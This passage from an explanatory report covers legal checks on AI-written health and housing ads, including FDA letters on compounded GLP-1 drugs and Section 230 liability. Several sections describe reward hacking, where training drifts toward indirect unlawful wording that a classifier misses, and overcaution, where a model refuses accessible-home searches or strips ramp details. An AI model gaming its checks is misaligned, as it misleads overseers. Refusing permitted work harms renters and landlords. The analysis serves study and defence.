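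A separate problem is that the claim about relief omits any comparison with a placebo. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients in a trial felt relief within two hours of taking the tablet, and that 45 of 100 felt it after taking a placebo. "Most patients felt relief" would be accurate, but readers could not learn from the advertisement that the drug itself accounts for only about 15 of the 60.

The FTC is the main regulator of advertising for nonprescription drugs, dietary supplements and many other health products. It requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. For health claims, that means competent and reliable scientific evidence, and the FTC generally expects randomized controlled trials in people.

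A company must have evidence for a health claim when it publishes the advertisement. One that advertises a supplement for better sleep without any evidence has broken the rule even if a later trial finds that the supplement works. Checking whether the claim is true is therefore not enough, and a language model can't tell from the text or its general knowledge what evidence the company had. The model needs the company's file, and it has to check whether the studies there tested the same product, at the same dose, on people like those in the advertisement.

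### "The same active ingredient"

The FDA's campaign against copies of weight-loss drugs involved a claim that could pass a fact-check. Wegovy and Ozempic are brand names for semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug. Specialist pharmacies also make, or "compound", their own semaglutide products, which the FDA does not review for safety or effectiveness.

The FDA permits copies of this kind while an approved drug is in short supply, according to PBS's report on the campaign. The shortage ended, but pharmacies may still compound a drug when a prescription is customized for a particular patient. Companies such as the online treatment seller Hims & Hers began offering "personalized" doses, which they argued had extra benefits. The word "personalized" made the product sound attractive and described the legal ground for selling it.

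On September 16, 2025, the FDA posted more than 100 letters to drugmakers and online prescribing companies. It was the first time federal health officials had acted against telehealth companies for promoting unofficial versions of prescription drugs, according to Fortune (2025). More than 50 of the letters went to companies that compound or make GLP-1 drugs. In these letters, the agency objected to claims that compounded products were "generic" versions of approved drugs, or that they had the same active ingredient and were equally safe and effective, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Sends Warning Letters to More Than 50 GLP-1 Compounders and Manufacturers* (2025).

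The FDA sent Hims & Hers two nearly identical letters, one for each of its websites. The central charge, as quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, was that the company's claims "imply that your products are the same as an FDA-approved product". The FDA said the claims were false or misleading, which made the products misbranded.

The company said it looked forward to engaging with the FDA and noted that its website and customer materials already carried a disclaimer, according to The Hill's *FDA takes aim at Hims & Hers, weight loss drugs*. JURIST's *US FDA issues warning letters to drug companies alleging misleading advertisements* (2025) confirms that both sites told customers the FDA does not approve compounded drugs.

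That reply has some merit. If the pharmacy uses semaglutide, the sentence about the active ingredient is true, and patients need to know it. A customer who also reads the disclaimer has the main facts. But that customer could understand that the FDA has not approved the product and still conclude that it is otherwise the same as Wegovy. Approval covers a finished product and the way its maker produces it, and the Wegovy trials tested Wegovy, not the pharmacy's product. A warning letter is also only the agency's position, and the company could have contested it in court.

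An LLM judge could easily get this wrong. If prompted to check whether the sentence is accurate, it would compare the ingredients and probably answer yes. It would also answer yes if prompted to check whether the page contains a disclaimer. The FDA's objection concerns what a customer would infer, so the rubric has to test directly whether an ordinary customer would think this product is equivalent to the approved one. This resembles the ordinary reader test in housing, except that someone then has to compare the customer's conclusion with scientific evidence.

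Other common claims have the same structure.

| Claim | What a customer may infer | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| "The same active ingredient as Wegovy" | The product works like Wegovy and is as safe | The pharmacy's records and any trials of the compounded product |
| "Clinically proven ingredients" | Trials tested this product | The trials, and the name of the product they tested |
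| "Personalized dose" | A clinician chose the dose for this patient | The prescription and the reason for the change |
| "Free consult" | The customer can talk to a clinician before paying | What happens after the customer submits the form |

### The letters of 2026

Companies kept using the wording after the first campaign. In March 2026, Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies* reported another round of letters over false or misleading claims about compounded GLP-1 drugs. The FDA had already announced that it would restrict access to the ingredients and monitor consumer advertising more closely. In February, Hims & Hers had dropped a plan to sell a compounded pill version of Wegovy for $49 a month, after pressure from regulators and legal action by Novo Nordisk, Wegovy's maker.

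FDA's *Join Josie* (2026), one of the letters in this round, is dated February 20 and followed a December 2025 review of the company's website. According to Global Key Solutions' case summary, *FDA WARNING_LETTER*, Join Josie claimed "the same active ingredient" as Wegovy three months after the agency publicly objected to that phrase. The company also presented itself on product labels as the maker of drugs that another business had compounded.

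A writing model could plausibly pick up such a phrase the way a competitor does. If dozens of telehealth sites use "the same active ingredient", a model trained on those sites will treat the phrase as standard copy, and a judge familiar with them has no reason to object. The letters don't show that this happened, because they concern what the companies published, not how they wrote it.

The FDA sent more letters on June 8. In *OrderlyMeds LLC dba OrderlyMeds* (2026), it told the company's chief medical officer that a review of the company's website had found significant violations. In a letter to Medica Weight Loss the same day, the FDA (2026) told the company to explain any delay if it could not fully address the matter within fifteen business days. The FDA also warned that, if the company is based abroad, officials may detain drugs that appear to be misbranded or refuse them entry.

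The duty to summarize a drug's risks falls on its manufacturer, packer or distributor, and some telehealth platforms had argued that drug advertising rules did not apply to them. TechTarget's *FDA cracks down on online advertising of compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2025) took the September letters as a sign that the agency was ready to regulate such platforms directly. FDA's *Kin Meds* (2026), from the February round, relies on section 502 of the federal drug statute, under which a compounded drug is misbranded if its advertising or promotion is false or misleading, regardless of the advertiser's role.

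### Medvi and the question of AI

Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi, a telehealth company known for building its business with AI, among the 30 recipients in the February round. Pharma Now's *Medvi's GLP-1 Model Exposes Compounding Enforcement Gaps* (2026) says that the company is valued at $1.8 billion and distributes compounded drugs without a licensed pharmacy of its own.

According to a promotional release on Newswire, the FDA's letter objected to false or misleading statements on Medvi's website about compounded semaglutide and tirzepatide, another weight-loss drug. That charge does not support treating the letter as a case of AI copy breaking the law. The release, which deserves some caution because it promotes a product, identifies the letter as number 721455, dated February 20, 2026. Join Josie and Kin Meds received letters about the same two drugs on the same day.

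The charge therefore concerns what Medvi told customers, not whether a person or a model wrote the statements or how the company used AI elsewhere in its marketing. The Elegant settlement over job advertisements is better evidence on AI authorship, because the Justice Department stated in that case that an AI tool had generated the text.

### When the required words are present and still mislead

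A checker that looks only for required disclosures can also pass an advertisement that a regulator considers deceptive. On July 29, 2026, the FTC, Utah's consumer protection agency and Los Angeles County's lawyers, acting for the people of California, sued Hims & Hers. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) is mainly about subscriptions and does not concern active ingredients. Its claims are still allegations.

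Hims advertised a "free consult" with a medical provider. Customers filled in a medical questionnaire and reached a final screen that showed "Due Now" as $0, with a button marked "Pay $0 today". According to the complaint, most never got a consultation. Instead, a provider prescribed a treatment without discussing it, and Hims charged the customer and started a subscription before the customer had seen what the treatment was.

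A paragraph on the screen, in smaller type near the button, disclosed that a customer who received a prescription would be buying an automatically renewing subscription at $147 every 90 days. The page would have passed a rubric that checked whether it disclosed the price, the renewal and the right to cancel. The FTC and its partners argue that it misled people anyway, because the free consultation and the $0 button gave the impression that there was no charge.

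Even a careful reader could not have known from the advertisement whether "free consult" was true, because that depended on how the company's providers handled the questionnaires. If the allegations are right, the same two words would be lawful for a clinic that lets patients talk to a doctor before they pay.

### How to test a reviewer for these rules

Missing disclosures need a different test from forbidden phrases. The developer can start with lawful mortgage advertisements and delete one required item at a time, such as the APR, the repayment period, or the notice about taxes and insurance. The reviewer should pass the original and flag each altered copy for the missing item. To test whether the reviewer uses the lender's records, the developer can keep the advertisement the same and change the records so that the advertised APR becomes false. If the verdict stays the same, the reviewer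 is not using the records.

Long lists of requirements create a particular problem with false alarms. Suppose a model checks four items in each advertisement and is right about each one 95% of the time, with independent errors. A lawful advertisement passes only if the model gets all four right, so the chance of a false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19

An advertisement that lacks one item passes only if the model misses the omission and judges the other three items correctly, which happens about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95^3). Among 1,000 advertisements, 50 of which lack one item, the model would flag about 48 of the unlawful advertisements and about 176 of the lawful ones. Nearly four in five flags would be wrong, and staff who had to review them all might stop paying attention.

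The developer can reduce these errors by having the model check fewer items. If an ordinary program checked three of the items without error and the model checked only the fourth, false alarms would fall from 176 to about 48. A program is well suited to checking the APR and the number of payments. The model is more useful for spotting an implied trigger such as "80 percent financing available".

No program can do the same for implied health claims. The developer could show the advertisement to ordinary customers, ask what they believe about the product, and compare their answers with the model's output. If most of them think the compounded drug is the same as Wegovy and the model's output doesn't include that claim, the model has failed to detect the claim that the FDA would pursue. Someone who can read a clinical trial would still have to decide whether the evidence supports what the customers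 believe.

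## Making legality a condition of training and release

A developer with a fairly accurate legal check still has to decide how to use its results when choosing between drafts. A penalty subtracts points from a draft's quality score for a suspected violation, while a gate removes suspect drafts and compares only the rest. Both can use the same classifier, but only the penalty lets good writing make up for a violation.

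### Penalty or gate

Write Q(x) for the quality score of draft x, and V(x) for the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the draft is unlawful. With a penalty of weight λ, the program keeps the draft with the highest value of:

U(x) = Q(x) − λ · V(x)

Listing B therefore beats listing A whenever:

Q(B) − Q(A) > λ · (V(B) − V(A))

In the earlier example, the reward model scored listing A at 1.0 and listing B at 2.2. If the classifier's estimates are 0.05 for A and 0.90 for B, then B wins for any λ below 1.2 / 0.85, or about 1.4. The developer could choose a larger λ, but the model might then write listing C, a livelier version of B with the same unlawful phrases.

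| Draft | Quality | Estimated probability of a violation | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 3 | Gate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Passes and wins |
| B | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.40 | −0.50 | Removed |
| C | 3.2 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 0.50 | Removed |

At λ = 2, A beats B but loses to C. At λ = 3, A wins until the model writes a draft that uses the same phrases and scores above 3.55. A reward model has no maximum score, and training pushes scores up, so a value of λ that works today may fail after the next round of training.

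A gate with threshold t uses a different rule:

winner = the draft with the highest Q(x) among those with V(x) < t

C can't win while the classifier rates it at 0.5 or more, however vivid it becomes. If every draft fails, there is no winner, and the tool has to write more drafts or ask a person. The hard rules in Liu and Wang's rubrics rank a lawful draft above an unlawful one but, unlike a gate, still produce a winner when all the drafts are unlawful.

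The argument for a penalty is that a gate ignores most of the classifier's uncertainty. A gate lets a draft rated 0.49 keep its full quality score but excludes one rated 0.51. If the classifier rated B at 0.49, B would pass the gate and win, whereas a penalty with λ = 3 would still put A ahead.

A penalty can also teach a model more during training. Many training methods compare each draft's reward r with the average for its group:

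advantage of draft i = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

If a gate gives every flagged draft the same low reward and flags all eight drafts in a group, no draft is above or below the average and the model learns nothing from them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a check that looked only at the final decision gave every answer full marks almost immediately, which also left training with no signal. A penalty would still separate a draft with one doubtful phrase from a draft with three, so it makes sense to use a penalty during training and a gate when choosing what to publish.

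### What a gate lets through

Suppose a writing tool produces 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are unlawful. Its classifier catches 95% of the unlawful drafts and wrongly flags 10% of the lawful ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful drafts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lawful drafts | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

The gate cuts the unlawful share from 10% to 0.6% (5 of 815), but nearly half of the drafts it flags (90 of 185) are lawful. These false flags hardly matter if the tool can write a replacement in a second, but they matter more if the flagged text is the only way to describe something about the home.

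The result also depends on how often the model writes unlawful drafts. If 500 of the 1,000 drafts were unlawful, the same classifier would pass 25 of them and 450 lawful ones, so 5.3% of the passed drafts would be unlawful. A developer therefore has reason to train the model to write fewer violations, and the obvious way is to use the classifier's verdicts as a reward.

### How a model learns what the classifier misses

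A classifier's errors are rarely random. Suppose 94 of the 100 unlawful drafts use plain wording, such as "no children", and the classifier catches them all. The other six use indirect wording, such as "a building of settled, grown-up neighbors", and it catches only one of them, which gives the same 95% catch rate.

The developer now keeps the best of every eight drafts that pass the gate and trains the model on these winners. As in the earlier best-of-8 example, the unlawful wording adds one standard deviation to a draft's score, and the model reproduces the winners' mix of wording exactly.

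| Rounds of training | Unlawful share of the model's drafts | Share of unlawful drafts the classifier catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 17% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 17% |
| 3 | 14% | 17% |

The plain wording disappears in the first round, which looks like a success. The indirect wording then roughly triples with each round, and after three rounds the model writes unlawful copy more often than it did at the start. The classifier's results would suggest the opposite, because it correctly flagged 9.5% of all drafts as unlawful before training and flags only 2.3% afterward. In this example, selection alone produces the result, without the model having to understand the law or intend to evade it. The inputs are invented, and real training is less exact.

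Researchers call this over-optimization. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the standard experiment, in which Gao and colleagues optimized a model against one reward model and scored its output with a separate one. The gap between the two scores shows how far the model is exploiting the first reward model's quirks. It appeared with both best-of-n selection and preference training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap grows predictably with optimization, and eventually the model's real quality falls while the score it is optimized for keeps rising.

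A model in training can exploit even a trivial quirk in its reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The model in training exploited this pattern until the training run collapsed. A fair housing classifier could similarly give high scores to listings containing "Equal Housing Opportunity" if the lawful listings in its training data usually carried that slogan.

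The evidence closest to a legal check comes from *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model for legal reasoning against an imperfect reward. On 320 questions held back from training, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier errors. Its answers grew by 86 words on average, with more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the reward rose while accuracy on a smaller set of questions fell from 50% to 33%, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

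A judge can pass a qualifying test and still cause this kind of failure. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, trained a small Chinese model on an LLM judge's choices to make its essays sound less artificial. The judge had picked the better text in all 16 test pairs, but it chose the shorter text in 68% of the training pairs. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, and the trained model wrote a median of 75. Balancing the lengths across the whole dataset didn't help.

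Qian caught the problem by setting a separate limit on length before the experiment began. This precaution takes little effort, and developers of advertising tools could copy it. A model trained to avoid legal flags can easily succeed by writing less, so a separate check should confirm that the listing still includes the rent, the number of bedrooms and the wheelchair ramp.

Retraining the classifier also helps. Fair housing lawyers could label a sample of drafts that passed, including the indirect ones, and the developer could add those labels to the classifier's training data before the next round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that updating a reward model with new human feedback slows over-optimization, though each update helps less than the last. The survey also cites work in which judges that reasoned before answering did better on validation tests, but lost much,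 and often all, of that advantage once developers trained models against them. A classifier that scores well on a fixed set of listings may therefore be less reliable as a training reward.

A developer should also keep the release gate out of training. Once a model has trained against a classifier, that classifier's approval is weak evidence that a draft is lawful. A separate classifier used only at release may miss some of the same violations, but the model will not have adapted to it.

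### Putting written rules into the reward

A classifier trained on labels learns the law indirectly, from examples. Developers have four main ways to use the written rules themselves.

A rule-based reward breaks a policy into small conditions, checks each one with a program or a language model, and converts the answers into points. For a mortgage advertisement, one condition might be that the text states a monthly payment, and another that it states the APR. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows how much training depends on an exact check. In that paper, a model had to explain a decision by naming the features that determined it. After 150 training steps against an exact check, its score on new cases rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

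A more lenient check accepted any set of features large enough to settle the decision. Training against that check raised the reported score to 0.940, but the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its answers, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. The difference between the two runs suggests that heavy training does little harm when the check is right, and that the danger comes from errors in the check that the model can find. A program can verify an APR exactly, but not how an ordinary reader would take "adult building", so any check on that part of the law will always leave some leniency to exploit.

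Rubric-based rewards suit these less exact questions. A language model grades each draft against a list of criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria the draft meets. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% on a separate, harder medical test around step 240. Its training score then kept climbing to 72% while its score on the separate test fell to roughly 28%. The same thing happened in science, where the separate score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Rubric Dropout* proposes randomly leaving out about 30% or 50% of the rubric during training so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. A developer who used this method for advertising law would still need to apply every rule at release.

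Another method, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason over the policy before it answers. The developer shows a model the written policy, collects examples in which it reasons correctly from that policy, and trains it on them until it can apply the rules without the text in its prompt. OpenAI trained o1, o3 and o4-mini on its general rules this way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). For a listing, such a model might work out that "adult building" is lawful only in housing for older persons and ask the landlord which kind of building he has. It could also reason carefully from an outdated rule.

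A run-time policy classifier receives the policy in its prompt and checks the text against it, so the developer can replace Chicago's rules with Houston's by changing the prompt, without retraining. In the 2026 experiments by Alloula and colleagues, most judges followed an unfamiliar rule well but often kept to their training when a rule contradicted it.

None of these experiments used advertising law. Zillow's fine-tuned chatbot from 2024 comes closest, but it learned from model answers about fair housing, not from a reward. The medical, legal and other results support the general claim that training against a fixed check does harm past some point, but they can't show where that point is for housing advertisements.

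### What developers' published rules require

The largest AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these influence what a general model does when a landlord types a request into a chatbot. Under the first version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, released in May 2024, the model was supposed to comply with applicable laws and not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity", as quoted in the company's *Introducing the Model Spec*.

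The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules bind everyone. System rules come from OpenAI, and neither application developers nor users can override them. Developer instructions rank next, followed by user instructions and then guidelines, which context alone can override. "Comply with applicable laws" is a system rule, so a landlord can't cancel it by asking the model to ignore housing law.

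The rule doesn't specify which law applies, though it gives the developer's and user's locations as examples of relevant context. Housing law usually depends on where the property is, so a landlord in Indiana who advertises a flat in Chicago is subject to Chicago's rules on vouchers. The edition also requires the model to tell the user when it leaves something out for legal reasons that go beyond the Spec's own limits, and why. That would be useful here, since a landlord who learns why "No vouchers" was removed also learns that he may not turn voucher holders away.

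Two examples in the same edition concern advertisements for a roommate in Brooklyn. In one, the user wants someone fun and active and adds "No white people". The approved response declines to include the racial exclusion and writes the rest of the advertisement. In the other, the user adds "No parents", and the approved response puts those words in the headline. Refusing that request counts as a violation of the Spec.

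Both examples illustrate rules about hateful and abusive content, not the rule about applicable law. The distinction makes sense under those rules because "No parents" isn't hateful. But federal law protects people with children from housing discrimination, and "No parents" excludes them. The advertisement may still be lawful because it is for a shared home. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate, although its decision doesn't bind courts in New York. For a self-contained flat, the same words would be unlawful outside qualifying housing for older persons. A model that learned from this example that "No parents" is acceptable could easily accept it in an advertisement for such a flat.

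OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The guidance now rests on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms and attending to the people a piece of work affects. A family reading a listing is better described as people the work affects than as "users", so the change could help in principle.

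Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. The stated purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" and less on preventing physical harm, which he thinks is a change for the worse. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a serious limitation for advertising, where a model hardly needs an example to reject "no Irish" but might need several to judge a mention of a church that is also a landmark.

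Anthropic trains its Claude models on a set of principles it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Either kind of document can include an instruction to respect the law, but the advertising rules themselves have to come from another source.

A published rule also describes how the developer wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. *SpecEval* (2025) addresses how to measure that difference. In the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI still acknowledges that its production models do not fully reflect the document, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

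### In the general model or at deployment

The best argument for building advertising law into the general model is that many landlords will never use anything else. Someone with one flat to let may ask a chatbot for a listing and paste the answer into a website. No company has set up a rubric for him, and nothing checks the draft before it is published, so the model itself has to avoid phrases like "perfect for a young couple".

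Training the model also prevents violations that a gate could only discard. As the 1,000-draft example shows, any gate works better when fewer unlawful drafts reach it. The clearest prohibitions are well suited to training because they rarely change. For example, "No Irish" has been unlawful in housing advertisements throughout the United States since 1968.

Much of the rest depends on facts that a model's developer can't know during training, such as the address, the type of building and the date the advertisement will appear. A model that finished training in spring 2026 would have learned the old federal test for discouraging credit applicants, which the CFPB replaced that July. A listing company has most of this information in its database and can use a form to ask the landlord for anything missing.

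Training a rule into the general model may also make the rule harder to correct later. Suppose a developer firmly trains a model to avoid mentioning retirees, which is prudent for most housing advertisements. A company that uses the same model for job advertisements, where "retirees welcome" is lawful, may then struggle to make it accept the phrase.

The Spec's ranking of instructions suggests a workable way to divide compliance between the general model and the listing service. A company can't tell the model to ignore the law, but it can supply the facts that make a phrase lawful, such as confirmation that a community qualifies as housing for people aged 55 and over. The model would then need only a few durable behaviors: refuse explicit exclusions, describe the home instead of the tenant, and ask about the address and building type when the answer depends on them. The listing service would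 handle the detailed rules, the current date and the release gate, so a lawyer could revise a paragraph of policy in an afternoon without retraining the model.

This division leaves a landlord who has only a chatbot without an independent check to block an unlawful ad. A model that asks where the flat is and looks up the current local rule would reduce the risk, but it would not replace that check.

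### The cost of excess caution

A developer could close that gap by making the model avoid any apparent reference to a protected class, but this would often harm the people the law protects. HUD's 1995 memorandum allows advertisers to describe accessibility features such as a wheelchair ramp, and a renter who uses a wheelchair needs to know about the ramp. An overcautious model could easily flag such a description as unlawful. With an early Zillow prompt, for example, the model refused a search for accessible homes.

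An average false alarm rate can hide this problem. In the 1,000-draft example, the classifier wrongly flagged 90 of 900 lawful drafts. Suppose 50 of those 900 mentioned a ramp, and the classifier flagged 40 of them and 50 of the other 850. The overall rate is still 10%, but the rate for lawful drafts that mention a ramp is 80%.

Training worsens the loss in the same way that it spreads indirect violations. Before the gate, 5.6% of the lawful drafts mentioned a ramp, but only 1.2% of those that pass do. If the model is trained on the passing drafts and its new drafts go through the same gate, the figure drops to about 0.3%. All the listings would then be lawful, but almost none would tell wheelchair users that they could get in.

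How cautious a gate should be depends on what happens after a flag. If a missed violation costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging a draft reduces the expected cost whenever the probability of a violation is above:

t = F / (F + M)

With M at $2,000 and F at $20 for a few minutes of a reviewer's time, the threshold is about 1%, so the gate should send almost anything doubtful to a person. If the tool instead deletes flagged sentences automatically, F rises well above $20 because it includes the harm to the renter who never learns about the ramp, and a 1% threshold would be far too strict. The formula also works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, which the developer has to check separately for each kind of phrase.

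Refusing to write the listing is usually the worst response, because the landlord will probably write it himself or find a tool with no checks. In OpenAI's 2025 examples, the approved answer to "No white people" removes the exclusion, explains why, and completes the rest of the request. A listing tool can do the same with "adult building". Its developers can test whether it keeps lawful accessibility details by adding a ramp, a grab bar or a ground-floor entrance to lawful listings and counting how many remain in the published text.

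## Who answers for an unlawful advertisement, and who checks

Suppose a landlord pastes a chatbot's draft of listing B into a rental website. The website, the company that sold the writing tool and the developer of the underlying model all contributed to the published advertisement, as did a brokerage if he hired an agent. US law almost always holds the landlord and the agent responsible, and it usually protects the website. Courts have hardly begun to consider the liability of the tool's seller and the model's developer.

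### The advertiser and the broker

The landlord published the listing, so section 804(c) applies to him no matter who or what wrote it. An agent who posts it for him is also liable and risks her license. The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (2026) told the state's roughly 434,000 licensees that responsibility for misleading AI advertising "rests with the licensee and their responsible broker, not the technology provider".

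The department compares an AI tool to an unlicensed assistant, whose work a broker must supervise. An agent who publishes AI output without reviewing it may be disciplined for negligence or misrepresentation, and her broker for poor supervision. Records of a review can help them show good faith. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Real Estate* likewise holds brokers responsible for the claims in their advertisements and recommends internal audits and regular training.

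These regulators license people and firms that sell property, so their statements don't determine whether a family deterred by a listing could also sue the maker of the AI tool.

In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the ordinary rules on employers' liability apply under the Fair Housing Act, so a brokerage is also liable for an unlawful listing that its agent posts in the course of her work. The Elegant settlement showed that employers are in a similar position with job advertisements.

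### Websites and Section 230

A newspaper can be liable for printing "no children" in a housing advertisement. A website that carries the same words usually is not, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

In 2008, the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions govern Chicago, applied this rule to housing advertisements on Craigslist, including one with the words "NO MINORITIES". Craigslist was not liable, though the people who wrote the advertisements still could be. The court observed that nothing in Craigslist's service induced users to express discriminatory preferences.

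The Ninth Circuit found a limit to the protection the same year, in a case against Roommate.com, a site that matched people looking for shared homes. Chief Judge Kozinski (2012) recounts in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* that users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them. They also listed the characteristics they wanted in a roommate, and the site used the answers to sort and match users. Users could add comments in an optional box.

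In 2008, the court held that Section 230 protected the site from liability for what users wrote in the comments box, but not for the questions or the searches and matches based on the answers, because those were the site's own work. A trial judge then ruled that these features violated the Fair Housing Act, ordered the site to stop using them, and awarded the plaintiffs nearly $495,000 in legal fees.

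Roommate.com nevertheless won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the Act does not cover the choice of a roommate. The court read "dwelling" to mean an independent living unit, partly because restricting whom people may live with would raise serious constitutional questions. Because users could lawfully choose roommates by sex or family status, the site could lawfully help them. The court canceled the order and the fees. Its reasoning would not help a landlord renting out a self-contained flat, or a website that asked him the same questions about tenants.

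The case therefore shows that a company can lose Section 230's protection without having broken the law.

### When the tool writes the words

Section 230 protects a service from liability for someone else's information. If a listing written with an AI tool includes the phrase "perfect for a young couple", who counts as having supplied the phrase may depend on how it got into the listing.

| Source of the phrase | Closest feature of Roommate.com | Argument for protecting the toolmaker |
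|---|---|---|
| The landlord typed it and the tool kept it | Comments box | Strong |
| The tool's form required him to describe his ideal tenant's age and family | Questionnaire | Weak |
| The tool added it without being asked | None | Weakest, because no user supplied the words |

A rental website could move from the first row to the last by adding a button that rewrites listings. A plaintiff might also cite the Seventh Circuit's remark about inducement to argue that a tool encourages discriminatory wording if it repeatedly selects drafts containing it because they are appealing. The company would answer that it never intended this.

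Even without Section 230, the plaintiff would have to show that section 804(c) covers the toolmaker's conduct. Its word "make" could describe a company whose software composes the text. The company could reply that it only gave a draft to a customer, who decided to publish it. The developer of the underlying model could add that it supplied a general system and never saw the listing. No US court appears to have ruled on these arguments for an AI-written advertisement.

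According to a July 2026 article in Techdirt's *liability* archive, the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own text and held it directly responsible, because they made statements that the linked pages did not. A German ruling on false claims is a limited guide to US housing law. Google also showed the summaries to the public itself, whereas a writing tool usually gives its draft to one customer.

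A Ninth Circuit ruling could make such disputes more expensive. In August 2026, the court decided in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that platforms will face long and costly lawsuits as a result. Masnick argues in Techdirt's *section 230* archive that the law's main benefit was to end weak cases early. A website can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a complaint about a user's listing, but if the judge refuses, it may have to defend the whole case before it can appeal.

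### The leasing chatbot that refused vouchers

The closest US case about automated housing statements ended in a settlement, which left open whether toolmakers are liable. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, asked about an apartment managed by the property company Harbor Group in Wheeling, near Chicago. A chatbot on Harbor Group's website told her that the company would not accept her voucher.

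Open Communities, a local fair housing group, investigated the chatbot's answers at more than 100 properties. In September 2023, the group and Richardson sued Harbor Group, the chatbot's supplier PERQ and others in federal court. Voucher holders are not a protected class under federal law, so the plaintiffs alleged a disparate impact on Black renters. According to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), Black people made up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area.

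Open Communities (2024) announced the settlement on January 31, 2024. Harbor Group agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income and to accept two years of monitoring. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports that Harbor Group had to send Open Communities its figures on voucher applications and denials in eight states. PERQ promised not to provide chatbot answers that violate the Act by automatically denying housing to voucher holders, and the parties agreed to work together on lawful answers. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, and the payment is confidential.

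The plaintiffs described the chatbot as "preprogrammed", which suggests that it repeated a policy someone had entered. The case is therefore not evidence that preference training produces unlawful statements. A language model given the same policy could repeat it just as consistently, even if it worded the refusal better.

Unlike the Elegant settlement, PERQ's promise addressed the source of the answers. A settlement with the D.C. Attorney General's office went further, requiring Entrata to review all its clients in places that prohibit discrimination against voucher holders. Entrata, a property software company, ran a leasing call center for a Washington building accused of such discrimination.

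Multifamily Dive also cites the SafeRent settlement as proof that suppliers face liability. A federal judge approved the tenant-screening company's $2.275 million settlement in November 2024. The settlement shows that plaintiffs can make a supplier pay, but it does not establish that the supplier broke the law, and the dispute was about decisions on applicants, not the wording of advertisements.

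### Six tasks for catching violations

An organization that publishes many advertisements can divide the checking into six tasks. Each task addresses at least one of the five reasons a preference judge passes unlawful text.

| Task | Cause it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers write and date the rules | Nobody asked about the law, or the judge has the wrong rule | The judge may misapply a correct rule |
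| Software supplies the address and property facts | The deciding fact is not in the text | The landlord's information may be false |
| A gate checks every draft | Other qualities outweigh the legal answer | Violations the check doesn't recognize |
| A trained reviewer decides uncertain cases | The judge can't apply the rule or lacks a fact | Confident mistakes, which never reach her |
| Lawyers audit a sample of passed drafts | Any of the causes above, after a draft has passed | Rare violations and differences between users |
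| Testers send matched requests | The violation is a difference between texts | Unlawful wording that every user receives |

For the Chicago flat, the lawyers would write the rule on vouchers, record the date they last checked it, and list the places where it applies. The software would attach the address and the landlord's answer about whether the building qualifies as housing for older persons. The gate would then block "adult building" and "No vouchers", and send the mention of St. Odile's Church to the reviewer.

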